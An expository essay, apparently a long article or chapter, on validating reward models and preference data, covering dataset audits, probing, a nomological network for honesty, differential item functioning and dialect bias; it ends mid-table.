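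Asking raters for their reasons is a poor substitute for measuring the text. The reasons participants gave for their choices followed their own perceptions of the response (0.55) much more closely than its measurable features (0.05 or less). The 0.55 may partly reflect the method, because participants gave their reasons and perceptions together, in answer to similar questions.

People differed in how much weight they gave length, but a median of six conversations per person was too few to estimate any individual's weight. Personal information improved predictions of held-out choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone's pooled ratings improved them by 1.11 points.

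### What preference datasets reward

If raters' own reasons leave out length and formatting, an auditor has to look for such features in the data. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, gave an AI judge pairs of responses from public datasets and asked which showed more of a trait, such as confidence. They then compared its answers with people's choices:

strength = κ × relevance

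Relevance is the share of pairs in which the judge could pick one response over the other, and κ is agreement beyond chance. Suppose the judge can pick the more confident response in 40% of pairs, and people prefer that response in 70% of those. With chance agreement at 50%, κ is (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.4. The strength is relevance times κ, or 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

In 10,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers, the traits most strongly associated with winning votes were structured formatting (0.17) and verbosity (0.16). Factual correctness came next at 0.11, followed by giving examples and sounding confident at 0.10 each. Visitors tended to vote against responses that were more concise (−0.09) or that admitted limits or uncertainty (−0.05).

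These results do not show that visitors care more about length than about facts. Two answers usually differ in length but may be equally accurate, so correctness is relevant to fewer comparisons and its measured association with visitors' choices is weaker. The AI judge may also have mistaken long or confident answers for accurate ones.

In MultiPref, different kinds of annotators judged the same pairs. The researchers found that verbosity had a strength of 0.30 to 0.32 for experts, 0.37 for non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. The experts may have ignored length more often, although this comparison alone cannot show whose preference was closer to the developer's intention.

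Findeis and colleagues mostly chose their traits in advance, whereas Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, used an algorithm to find traits in seven preference datasets. They converted both responses in each pair into vectors with a text-embedding model and subtracted one vector from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each input using a few of its learned features, then reduced the difference to about four active features out of 32. A language model described each feature in words, and the researchers estimated its association with people's choices after adjusting for length.

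Their method separates the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. In PRISM, answers to the same prompt often differ in tone or in whether the model engages at all. In Community Alignment, whose creators prompted one model for answers with diverse values, the answers differ more in content. PRISM's labels can therefore provide less evidence about how people choose between values, however carefully they rated the answers. An auditor can find such construct underrepresentation before paying for any labels.

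Expressed preferences also conflicted between datasets. Reddit and Chatbot Arena users favoured flippant jokes, while HH-RLHF annotators disliked them. HH-RLHF annotators preferred responses that avoided violent or illegal requests, whereas refusing a request in Chatbot Arena lowered a response's win rate by 31 percentage points. A developer who pools such datasets combines "preferred" labels that measure different things.

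The two audits roughly agree about refusals in Chatbot Arena, despite using quite different methods. Findeis and colleagues report a strength of −0.05. Movva and colleagues' figure is −0.31, but they found the refusal feature in just 16% of pairs, and −0.31 × 0.16 is also about −0.05. For formatting, the same calculation gives 0.19 × 0.45, or about 0.09, while Findeis and colleagues report a strength of 0.17. Part of that gap may arise because only Movva and colleagues adjusted for length.

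A correlation can still mislead about what annotators value. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasized sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower, although three quarters of the annotators identified as centrist or left-leaning. After reading examples, the researchers concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. A reward model might learn to penalize the topic even on prompts where it is relevant.

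Movva and colleagues also showed that one of these preferences affects training. They reversed the labels on the 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained a small reward model on the altered data. Its accuracy on a safety benchmark rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (chance is 25%), and its other scores did not detectably fall.

### Looking for separate traits inside one score

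The matrix can test whether a reward model separates traits only if the model has a separate output for each trait, and an ordinary reward model gives only one overall score. An auditor can correlate that score with human ratings of correctness and warmth, but high correlations with both are not a fault if the developer wants answers to be correct and warm. Wang and colleagues trained reward models to predict all five HelpSteer2 attributes, so a matrix of five traits and two methods would be possible for those models. For Bradley-Terry models, an auditor should also calculate correlations within prompts, because the general level of the scores for each prompt is arbitrary.

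Probing looks for separate traits in the model's internal representation instead. An ordinary reward model turns a prompt and response into a vector h, then multiplies it by a set of weights w to get the reward, h · w. A researcher probes the model by freezing it and training a simple classifier to predict some attribute, such as correctness, from h. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MRMBench, a benchmark of six such tasks. The harmlessness labels come from PKU-SafeRLHF, and those for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity come from the original HelpSteer.

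On the easier version, which has two labels per task, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 79.6%, compared with 75.2% for the baseline Llama. Harmlessness improved most, from 80.4% to 90.9%, while correctness rose only from 69.4% to 72.6%. The researchers don't make clear whether the baseline had also had some reward training. No reward model did well on all six tasks.

Some of the high scores may not reflect any information about the attribute. Five reward models with 2 to 8 billion parameters all scored exactly 90.9% on complexity. That could happen if each classifier gave almost every response the more common label. However, Huo and colleagues say they balanced the labels.

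A probe can also succeed when the reward does not depend on the attribute. Suppose h contains two numbers, the correctness of a response and its length, and w is (0, 1). A probe could recover correctness perfectly from h, but the reward would be length alone. In the original HelpSteer, correctness and helpfulness labels correlated at 0.85, so a classifier could also do well on the correctness task by detecting general helpfulness.

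Huo and colleagues offer evidence that probe accuracy tracks how policies behave after training. They trained ten reward models on different amounts of preference data, used each to train a policy, and compared the policies' responses with those of the starting model. For every attribute, probe accuracy correlated above 0.8 with the policy's win rate on that attribute. But the reward models differed mainly in size and amount of data, so all their abilities may have improved together. Discriminant evidence would require the correctness probe to predict a policy's correctness better than it predicts, say, its coherence.

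### Agreement through shared errors

Convergent evidence is weaker when the methods are less independent, and two reward models trained on overlapping data may hardly count as two methods. Suppose that 30% of the variance in each model's scores comes from the quality of the responses, 50% from an error that both models learned from the same labels, and 20% from error peculiar to each. The models' scores then correlate with each other at 0.80, but with quality at only √0.30, or about 0.55. A third model trained on the same data would add another set of agreeing scores but no new evidence about the shared error.

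Open reward models can disagree widely and still share faults. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten of them score every word and word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The rankings differed greatly, even between models from the same developer, but the researchers found a systematic tendency to give low scores to words for certain groups, including gay people, Black people and Jews.

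The ten models were all built on versions of Gemma 2 or Llama 3, and the researchers suggest that training for harmlessness may have caused the bias. If abusive responses in safety data often mention these groups, separate models could learn to penalize the words themselves. An auditor who treated the models' agreement on such words as convergent evidence would be mistaking a shared prejudice for a sign that the models measure what developers intend.

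Human and AI labels can share errors too. In MultiPref, some of the agreement between GPT-4 Turbo and people would come from both favouring longer answers. A stronger comparison would use a method with different weaknesses, such as running a program or having an expert check each claim against its source. These methods cover only part of what developers mean by helpfulness, but extra length alone doesn't make a failing program pass its tests.

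## Nomological networks: testing a whole pattern of expected relations

A correlation matrix compares only a few measures. Cronbach and Meehl wanted to check a measure against everything theory predicts about it, including differences between groups, changes over time and the results of experiments. They called this set of expected relations a nomological network, meaning a network of laws. The laws, which may be merely statistical, can connect constructs to each other, constructs to observations, or observations to each other.

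On this view, the network also gives the construct its meaning. The concept of temperature began with feelings of hot and cold. People then noticed that mercury expands as things feel hotter, that different observers agree on the reading of a mercury column, and that samples of one material melt at nearly the same reading. Kinetic theory later explained why. Physicists can now speak of the temperature of the sun, which nobody can measure with an ordinary thermometer, because the term is part of a well-tested theory. To say what honesty is, a developer would likewise set out the laws in which it occurs, and some of those laws must have observable consequences.

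### A network for honesty

Suppose a developer wants a reward model that scores honesty. The developer could use the definition in *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). A model lies when it contradicts its belief to make someone accept a falsehood, and its belief is the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie. The developer might add that a response should express as much doubt as the model has, judging by how much its answers to such neutral prompts vary.

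An ordinary reward model cannot measure honesty in this sense. Imagine that one language model believes a bridge opened in 1937 and another believes it opened in 1932. "It opened in 1937" is honest only from the model that believes it, but a reward model that reads just the prompt and response must score the sentence the same way both times. So assume that the developer also supplies the model's neutral answers and a log of its actions. Before looking at any scores, the developer could then fix these predictions:

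| Prediction | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Across ordinary responses, the reward rises with factual accuracy | No correlation, or a negative one |
| When the model's belief is false, stating it earns more than contradicting it with the truth | The true statement scores as high or higher |
| Hedged answers win when the model's neutral answers vary, and direct answers win when they agree | The same style wins in both cases |
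| Padding that adds no claims leaves the reward unchanged | A consistent rise or fall |
| Flattery that contradicts the model's neutral assessment lowers the reward | No change, or a rise |
| Admitting that a step failed earns more than claiming that it worked | The false report scores as high or higher |
| Where all models have stable beliefs, those that lie less earn more, even if they know less | The ranking follows the models' knowledge |
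| A policy trained on the reward lies less than before | No change, or more lies |

The developer would also have to decide in advance how large a difference counts.

Some of these predictions are riskier than others. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) repeats Meehl's later demand that tests put a theory in "grave danger", meaning that the theory would probably fail them if it were false. The prediction about accuracy is fairly safe, since almost any measure of quality should rise with accuracy. The prediction that a sincere mistake will score higher than an insincere truth is much riskier, because a reward for accuracy would do the opposite. A developer who also wants accuracy should score it separately.

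More accurate language models are not always more honest. Ren and colleagues gave models reasons to lie about 1,500 facts, then asked about the same facts neutrally. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) gives a similar example: Qwen 2.5 7B had a higher honesty score than Llama 3.1 8B (60% against 56%) but was much less accurate (50% against 64%). These are old models. The negative correlation may also be partly an artefact, because Ren and colleagues did not count a response as a lie if the model had no consistent belief. A model that knows little can therefore be counted as lying about fewer facts, so the prediction in the table covers only facts on which every model has a stable belief.

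For doubt, Fein and colleagues fixed an expected order before testing their five reward models:

r(right, direct) ≥ r(right, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, direct)

All five got the last comparison backwards. Their accuracy also fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer was hedged.

Human judgements could teach a reward model to penalize hedging. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that hedges placed only where the AI was wrong cut people's acceptance of those turns from 59% to 34%. But when the AI's own uncertainty determined the placement, some hedges appeared on correct turns, and people's correctness ratings for those turns fell from 81.9 to 59.3 out of 100.

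To test this prediction, a developer has to compare the rewards for hedged and unhedged answers while holding correctness fixed, as Fein and colleagues did, or better still, the model's actual uncertainty. Simply correlating hedges with rewards can mislead. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 64.0% of models' hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of their unhedged ones. A reward of 1 for every right answer and 0 for every wrong one would therefore average 0.36 for hedged answers and 0.60 for the rest, and would seem biased against hedging even though it depends only on correctness.

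### When a prediction fails

Cronbach and Meehl say a prediction may fail because the test does not measure the construct, the theory is wrong, or the experiment was faulty.

All three explanations could apply to the results on hedging. The five reward models may not measure honesty, which would be unsurprising because their developers trained them on general preferences. The expected order may be wrong, because Fein and colleagues added the same hedge to every answer whether or not any model was unsure of it, and saying "I'm not entirely sure" without reason is not especially honest. Or the test may have been unfair, because a reward model that mistakes a wrong answer for a right one should prefer it without a hedge.

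To examine this last possibility, the researchers removed from each reward model's internal representation the direction that best separated hedged answers from direct ones. After that, all five models scored direct answers higher on questions where they had ranked the plain answers correctly, and hedged answers higher where they had not. The models apparently had some usable information about which questions they could rank correctly, but a general tendency to score hedged answers lower had hidden it. This suggests that much of the fault lay in the rewards.

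A developer may instead revise the network. If the reward rises with flattery, for instance, the developer might conclude that polite exaggeration is compatible with honesty. Cronbach and Meehl allow such changes but require fresh data to test the new version, since otherwise a researcher could adjust the theory to fit any result. They want negative evidence to serve as a "stop sign" for users until someone reconciles the test with the construct.

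They also ask for an estimate of how much of a score reflects the construct. Suppose an honesty reward correlates at 0.40 with length, across responses whose length has nothing to do with their honesty. Then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the variance in the reward is unrelated to honesty. If the reward also correlates at 0.60 with an independent test of honesty, a tentative lower limit for the share that reflects honesty is 0.60², or 36%. The true share would be between 36% and 84%, provided that the test doesn't have the same errors as the reward.

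### Whether matching the network is enough

Freiesleben (2026) argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that researchers should build a network before they write a benchmark. To measure reasoning, they would specify the tasks that make it up and how it relates to other capabilities, such as working memory. They would then design and validate a test for each task, combine the results into capability scores, and check whether the correlations between capabilities match the network. If not, they would revise the tests or the network. Researchers who skip the network may leave out part of reasoning without noticing. Freiesleben thinks Messick's and Kane's approaches help justify using a score but give little guidance on what a complex construct means.

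Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, reject the idea that validity consists in such a pattern. They argue that a test is valid only if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores, so researchers should study how the attribute produces the scores rather than how it relates to other attributes. This matters for rewards because different qualities can have similar correlations. If the honest responses in a dataset happen to be plainly worded, a reward for plain wording will look much like a reward for honesty.

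Freiesleben replies that this standard is too demanding for language models. It is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an inner attribute, rather than to behave in ways that resemble human reasoning. Research on models' internals has mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or the Golden Gate Bridge. Giving up words like "reasoning" would go too far, because people find them useful for predicting what models do. Borsboom and colleagues also complain that psychologists' networks are too loose to single out one construct. Freiesleben answers that psychologists can give each participant only so many tests, while running another benchmark on a language model is easy. If a capability does cause behaviour, it will also produce correlations, so a good measure must at least fit the network.

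This reply shows that fitting the network is necessary, but Borsboom and colleagues are still right that it is not sufficient, because adding benchmarks does not help if the same confound affects them all. Their standard is also easier to meet for some rewards than for capabilities. Honesty, as defined above, is a relation between a response and the model's neutral answers, which a developer can change directly. If the response remains "It opened in 1937" but the neutral answers are changed from 1937 to 1932, the honesty reward should fall, while a reward for plain wording would stay the same. It is harder to say what a developer would change to alter helpfulness alone.

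### Borrowing networks from people

Building a network from nothing is hard, so Freiesleben suggests starting with human psychology. For reasoning, the starting point is the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which arranges human abilities in a hierarchy from narrow tasks to general ability. This keeps technical terms close to the meanings readers expect. Freiesleben accepts that reasoning may relate to other abilities differently in language models than in humans, and that researchers may have to revise the network.

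Sühr and colleagues object that test makers calibrate human tests on human populations, so a model's score may not mean the same thing as a person's. A score in the human range is poor evidence that it does. Personality questionnaires often use a scale from 1 to 5 and reverse the scoring of some items. If half the items are reversed, a model that answers 4 to everything scores 4 on ordinary items and 2 on reversed ones, for an average of 3. That is within the range of human averages on one such test, 2.89 to 3.66.

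Relations between traits and behaviour may not transfer either. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, describes work by Zakazov and colleagues that simulated Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter tells participants to give a learner electric shocks. Models prompted to be highly agreeable disobeyed much earlier than models with no personality prompt, and many stopped before the learner showed distress. Lin treats this as a reversal of the expected network. But "agreeable" may combine compliance with the experimenter and kindness to the learner, and the prompt may have mainly increased kindness. Cronbach and Meehl would then suggest splitting the construct in two and testing again.

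Juan Manuel Contreras, in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested whether models' descriptions of themselves match their behaviour. To avoid borrowing human concepts, Contreras used a questionnaire about habits such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers. Each model answered 300 items 30 times, and the five scales were internally consistent (alpha of at least 0.93). But the models' scores correlated only 0.09 on average with 151 people's ratings of the models' actual responses.

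Noisy human ratings do not explain most of this gap. People's ratings of caution were the most reliable, yet their correlation with the models' self-descriptions was −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less cautious than average, while people rated it almost two standard deviations more cautious. The correlation for verbosity was higher (0.40), but with only 25 models, even that estimate is compatible with zero. The honesty network should therefore not include a prediction that honest models will describe themselves as honest.

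AI judges may be a poor way to confirm models' self-descriptions. On responsiveness (how well a model adapts to and engages with the user), self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. The difference was statistically significant in a single test without correction for multiple comparisons, so it needs replication.

Human psychology is still relevant to reward modelling because the raters are often people. Research on fatigue, halo effects and unstable opinions can predict how they will label responses. A reward model trained on their labels may reproduce the effects of fatigue, so a developer can look for those effects in its scores but should not assume that the model works like a rater. Predictions about the policy or AI judges need evidence from language models. An AI judge's halo effect, for example, may differ from a person's. Lin recommends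 developing "computational analogs" of human constructs, which keep a construct's role in explaining behaviour without assuming that models work as people do.

### The lack of a settled theory

Honesty is a relatively easy case because an established definition of lying already implies several predictions. Helpfulness and harmlessness have little settled theory from which to derive predictions. One developer might expect a helpfulness reward to rise when a response corrects a mistake the user did not ask about, while another might consider the correction a distraction. Cronbach and Meehl considered public validation impossible unless a construct's users accept substantially the same network. If one researcher takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces one of them that a test is valid may count against the test for the other.

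Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify validity with networks, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Larsen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ALIGNS*, attribute this to limits on survey length, which keep most studies to between 7 and 30 questions. They trained a language model to map more than 550,000 questionnaire items by the constructs they appear to measure. Even anxiety, the example Cronbach and Meehl used, was hard to separate from depression. Items from a widely used anxiety scale had an average similarity of 0.75 with each other and 0.68 with items from the matching depression scale. A similar map of rating criteria could reveal that two supposedly separate criteria mean nearly the same thing. Establishing whether responses that satisfy one also tend to satisfy the other would require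 actual ratings.

A weak theory also makes a failed prediction less informative. Suppose a developer is 70% confident that a reward measures its construct and 90% confident that the experiment is sound. The prediction is certain to succeed if the measure, theory and experiment are all sound, and otherwise succeeds half the time. If it fails, and the three are independent, Bayes' rule gives:

| Construct | Confidence in theory before | Confidence in theory after | Confidence in measure after |
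|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty (stronger theory) | 95% | 88% | 25% |
| Helpfulness (weaker theory) | 60% | 36% | 52% |

The starting figures are invented, but the same failure counts far more against the honesty measure than against the helpfulness measure. For helpfulness, the developer can reasonably blame the theory and keep the reward model.

Several failed predictions are harder to explain away than one, provided that they depend on different assumptions. A developer might replace "helpfulness" with narrower qualities, such as answering the question asked or giving instructions that work, and derive a few predictions for each that most users would accept. If those predictions rest on different parts of the theory and are tested with different kinds of experiment, but all fail, the reward model is the most likely cause because all the tests share it.

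## Group comparisons: differential item functioning

A nomological network can include the prediction that a measure works the same way in different groups, which psychologists call measurement invariance. The prediction fails if, say, one group takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Retests would not reveal the difference, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, and pooling the groups' labels would combine two constructs under one name.

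Test makers check each item for differential item functioning (DIF), a difference in how two groups respond to the item after their members are matched on the construct. Without the matching, DIF is easy to confuse with a real difference between the groups on the construct.

Suppose 100 raters from group A and 100 from group B say which of two answers is more helpful, and one answer is warmer than the other. 70% of group A and 50% of group B choose the warmer answer. The developer also knows from other questions how much each rater likes warmth, and sorts the raters into a low band and a high band. Either of these invented patterns would produce the same totals:

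| Pattern | Band | Group A choosing the warmer answer | Group B choosing the warmer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different values | Low | 10 of 25 | 30 of 75 |
| Different values | High | 60 of 75 | 20 of 25 |
| DIF | Low | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| DIF | High | 40 of 50 | 30 of 50 |

In the "different values" pattern, 40% of the low band and 80% of the high band choose the warmer answer in both groups. Group A contains more people who like warmth, and a developer may well want the reward to reflect that. In the DIF pattern, the groups have the same mix of tastes, but people with the same taste answer differently depending on their group, so something besides a taste for warmth must be affecting their choices. Perhaps group B thinks tone has nothing to do with helpfulness, or finds this answer sarcastic.

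### The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio

A traditional method, the Mantel-Haenszel test, compares the groups within each band and then combines the bands. Let a and b be the numbers in group A who choose the warmer and the cooler answer, c and d the same numbers for group B, and n the total in the band. The common odds ratio is:

α = Σ(a × d / n) / Σ(b × c / n)

For the DIF pattern, this gives:

α = (30 × 30/100 + 40 × 20/100) / (20 × 20/100 + 10 × 30/100) = 17/7 = 2.43

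Among raters with the same taste for warmth, the odds of choosing the warmer answer are about 2.4 times as high in group A as in group B. For the "different values" pattern, this odds ratio is exactly 1, which means there is no differential item functioning.

The Educational Testing Service, a large American test maker, converts the odds ratio to a scale on which zero means no DIF:

Δ = −2.35 × ln(α) = −2.09

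The minus sign means only that group A chose the warmer answer more often. *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková, 2026) gives the usual cut-offs. An absolute value below 1 is negligible, one from 1 to 1.5 is moderate, and one above 1.5 is large. At 1.5, if half of one group gets a question right, about 35% of matched people in the other group do.

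The effect in the example, 2.09, is big enough to be classed as large. But the full rule, which Maeda and Lu (2025) set out in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, also requires a large effect to be significantly greater than 1. The standard error is 0.71, so the effect is only about 1.5 standard errors above 1, below the 1.64 that a one-sided test at the 5% level requires. The item therefore counts as moderate, even with 200 raters. About 235 raters answering in the same proportions would be enough for it to count as large.

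Many preference datasets have far fewer raters per pair than that. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 have at most five, and the original HelpSteer has one annotator per response. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of raters, so with 20 raters it would be about 2.3, which is larger than the effect. Maeda and Lu say that school tests need hundreds or even thousands of test-takers per group for each item.

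One way around this is to have every annotator rate a small shared set. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) reports a mean of about four annotators per comment in the hate speech corpus that Sachdeva and Boudol used. But the corpus also has 70 reference comments with more than 200 ratings each, which its creators used to build the scale. A preference dataset with a similar shared set could support DIF tests on that set, though not on the rest of the data.

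The Mantel-Haenszel test can also miss DIF that changes direction. If group A chose the warmer answer more often in the low band and less often in the high band, the two effects could cancel. In the example, the odds ratios within the bands are 2.25 and 2.67, so combining them does little harm. Logistic regression can detect both kinds of difference:

log-odds of choosing the warmer answer = β₀ + β₁θ + β₂G + β₃θG

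Here θ is the rater's taste for warmth, and G is 0 for one group and 1 for the other. β₂ measures a constant difference between matched raters from the two groups, and β₃ measures a difference that depends on their taste. Different methods can disagree about the same item. In simulations, Cichrová and colleagues found that some common measures of DIF understated it or classified it inconsistently. A flag is therefore better treated as a reason to examine the item than as proof of DIF.

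### Persons, items and groups in reward data

A school test has an obvious person (the pupil), item (the question) and group (boys and girls, for instance). Reward data allow several translations, and each answers a different question:

| Person to match | Item | Group | What DIF would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rater | A pair of responses and the question about it | The rater's age, culture or profession | Raters with the same taste answer this question differently |
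| Response | One criterion in a rubric | The response's dialect, language or topic | Equally good responses get different scores on this criterion |
| Language model under test | A benchmark prompt | The model's developer, or the language of the prompt | Equally safe or able models behave differently on this prompt |

Developers have to match people, rather than responses, to find out whether those people understand the question the same way. This is true even though developers want to measure the responses.

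Test makers can also check for differential rater functioning, where a rater's severity depends on what is being judged. Sachdeva and Boudol tested nine AI raters for this, using 5,990 comments for which at least 75% of the human annotators agreed on a single target, such as a religious or ethnic group. They report that the AI raters differed systematically from people in their sensitivity to the target's identity. An AI judge like this could be strict about insults to one group and lenient about insults to another, and a single severity figure would average the two.

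### Matching when no answer is correct

Total scores are a reasonable basis for matching pupils on a mathematics test because each question has a correct answer, but preference questions usually have none. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) fits a Rasch model to annotators' labels and treats each annotator's estimated "ability" as only a tendency to call things hateful. Similarly, a count of how often a rater chose the warmer answer measures only a tendency to choose warmer answers, and the count will also be wrong if the rater misreads the question.

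Matching on the total is therefore circular. Suppose group B's reading of "helpful" lowers the log-odds of choosing the warmer answer by d on every pair. For a rater with taste θ and a pair with threshold δ, the log-odds are:

(θ − δ) − d = (θ − d) − δ

The left side describes a rater in group B who has taste θ but reads the question differently, and the right side describes a rater with a weaker taste for warmth who reads it as the developer intended. Both make each choice with the same probability, so the developer cannot tell them apart from these pairs, however many labels it collects. Matching on totals would compare each misreading rater in group B with someone in group A who actually cares less about warmth, and every item would pass.

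Matching on the total can also mislead when only some pairs are affected. Suppose group B reads three of ten pairs differently, and each is shifted by 1 logit, so the average shift across all ten is 0.3. After matching, those three pairs appear shifted by only about 0.7, and the seven unaffected pairs appear to have DIF of about 0.3 in the opposite direction.

Developers can avoid this problem by matching raters on anchor items, which both groups are known to understand alike. To measure a taste for warmth, a developer might show raters two replies with identical information, one of which opens with a friendly greeting, and ask which they would rather receive. The question does not mention helpfulness, so how each group interprets that word should not affect the answers. The developer would match raters from the two groups who answered many such items similarly, then compare their answers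 to the questions about helpfulness.

Statistics alone cannot show that the anchor items work the same way in both groups. Choosing as anchors the items on which the groups differ least assumes that most items do, which is part of what the developer wants to find out. Better evidence would come from outside the choice data, such as interviews in which people from each group explain what they thought the question meant.

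Sachdeva and Boudol fitted one scale to human ratings and another to AI ratings, then aligned the two using a single item, the sentiment of the comment, as the anchor. The AI raters were reluctant to report dehumanization, violence and genocide, so the gaps between these items and the milder ones were wider on the AI scale than on the human scale. If AI raters use the sentiment item differently from humans, every other item's position would be off by the same amount, but the gaps between those items, on which the finding depends, would not change. The two scales ranked the comments similarly (a correlation of 0.916), so an overall comparison would have missed the item-level differences.

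### Comparisons of human annotators

Nobody appears to have published a DIF analysis of the annotators in a reward model's training data. The closest formal test on human labels concerns hate speech. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) uses multi-group factor analysis to compare older with younger annotators, and people who scored high and low on each of five personality traits. This method fits the same model of how the items relate to the constructs in each group and tests whether the groups can share the same parameters. Strict invariance, the most demanding version of the test, failed for age and personality. However, it requires even the random error in each item to be equal across groups, so it can fail merely because one group answers more carelessly. The paper notes that its results do not directly show how people's beliefs about hate speech differ.

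Other comparisons do not match the annotators, so they cannot separate DIF from differences in values. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) found that raters who identify as African American or LGBTQ labelled comments differently from other raters in several cases. Some models trained on labels from these African American or LGBTQ raters outperformed models trained on more labels from randomly assigned annotators, which is a good reason to care about who the raters are, whatever caused the difference in labels.

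*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) collected about 23,000 judgements by asking ten people for each everyday scenario which action was preferable. The demographic groups recorded chose actions that expressed a given trait at similar rates. However, most participants came from the United States and the United Kingdom, and similar averages can hide DIF. If group A favours the trait-expressing action more than group B in one scenario and less in another, their overall rates may be equal even though both scenarios work differently for the two groups.

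*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes the largest comparison, HUMAINE, a project of the recruitment company Prolific. HUMAINE recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Each person talked with two anonymous models at once and chose between them. The researchers then estimated rankings of 28 models for different groups. On average, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over, while in Britain it fell from second to tenth.

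These figures show that a developer who recruits mostly young raters may get a different ranking of models, but they don't show why. Participants chose their own topics, so older and younger people may have been judging different kinds of conversation. They might also want different things from the same conversation, or understand the questions differently. Older people declared ties more often (12.5% of comparisons, against 9.7% for the youngest group), perhaps because they saw less difference between the models or were more reluctant to choose. A test for DIF would need people of different ages to judge the same conversations, along with anchors for what they value.

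### Comparing reward scores across prompts

Preference labels don't determine the overall level of a reward model's scores for each prompt. When groups' prompts differ, a lower average score for one group's answers may therefore reflect only arbitrary differences in level between the prompts.

The constants can change which answers a developer keeps. If two answers to one prompt score 3 and 2, and two answers to another score 1.5 and 0.5, a developer who keeps the two highest-scoring answers keeps both answers to the first prompt. Adding 2 to the second prompt's scores raises them to 3.5 and 2.5, so the developer keeps one answer to each prompt, even though the ranking within each prompt is the same.

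Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) measured this effect in *Poolwise*. They used six public reward models to select the top 30% of responses to 378 HelpSteer prompts, then checked how helpful people had rated the selected responses. Next, they adjusted each score by subtracting the model's average score for separately generated answers to the same prompt. This kept the ranking of responses within each prompt but replaced 23% to 50% of the selected responses. The average helpfulness rating of the selected responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

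Before the subtraction, the levels had helped to identify prompts whose responses people rated highly, so they were not pure noise. But high accuracy within prompts did not guarantee useful levels. The researchers also trained matched models with and without each prompt's average rating as a target. At the larger of two sizes, the models trained without it were slightly more accurate within prompts (76.1% against 75.3%) but selected responses rated 0.12 points lower. An auditor comparing groups should therefore compare scores within the same prompt where possible, or first show that scores from different prompts share a scale.

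### Dialect and user profiles

The closest evidence on whether reward models treat groups alike concerns dialect. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 public reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and sound patterns. They took 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, a benchmark that pairs each prompt with a preferred and a rejected response, and used rule-based software to rewrite the prompts and responses in the dialect. This matches responses across dialects, since the two versions should have the same content and deserve the same ranking.

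All 17 models ranked the rewritten responses less accurately, by an average of four percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model correctly favoured a refusal when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but favoured a response that supplied a number when it was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

The arbitrary level of reward scores should have little effect on the accuracy comparison, because each choice is between two responses to the same prompt. The translation is a more serious concern. Dialect speakers had approved the software's grammatical rules, but student linguists had rated the naturalness of text with its spelling changes at only 3 out of 5. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from unnatural text rather than dialect.

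On RewardBench, all 17 models scored the original wording above the African American Language rewrite, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. Results were mixed on 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, most of them social media posts. Six models scored the mainstream version significantly higher, nine scored the African American Language version higher, and two showed no clear difference. This test was also imperfect, because the posts had no prompts and reward models are not trained on such text. Together, the results are better evidence that the models are less accurate on the rewritten benchmark than that they generally score the dialect lower.

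Mire and colleagues also gave the models prompts in African American Language and compared their scores for responses in that dialect and in mainstream English. Every model scored the mainstream response higher. Whether this is a fault depends on what users want. The researchers describe it as steering people away from their own dialect, but they also cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. A developer would have to ask speakers what they want before deciding how a valid reward model should score these responses.

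Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, changed the description of the user instead of the response. GPT-4o answered 127 questions without knowing anything about the person asking. Three reward models then scored the same answers again with a psychological profile added to each question. The shifts below are in standard deviations, relative to the scores without a profile:

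| Reward model | Distressed, vulnerable user | Driven, assertive user |
|---|---|---|
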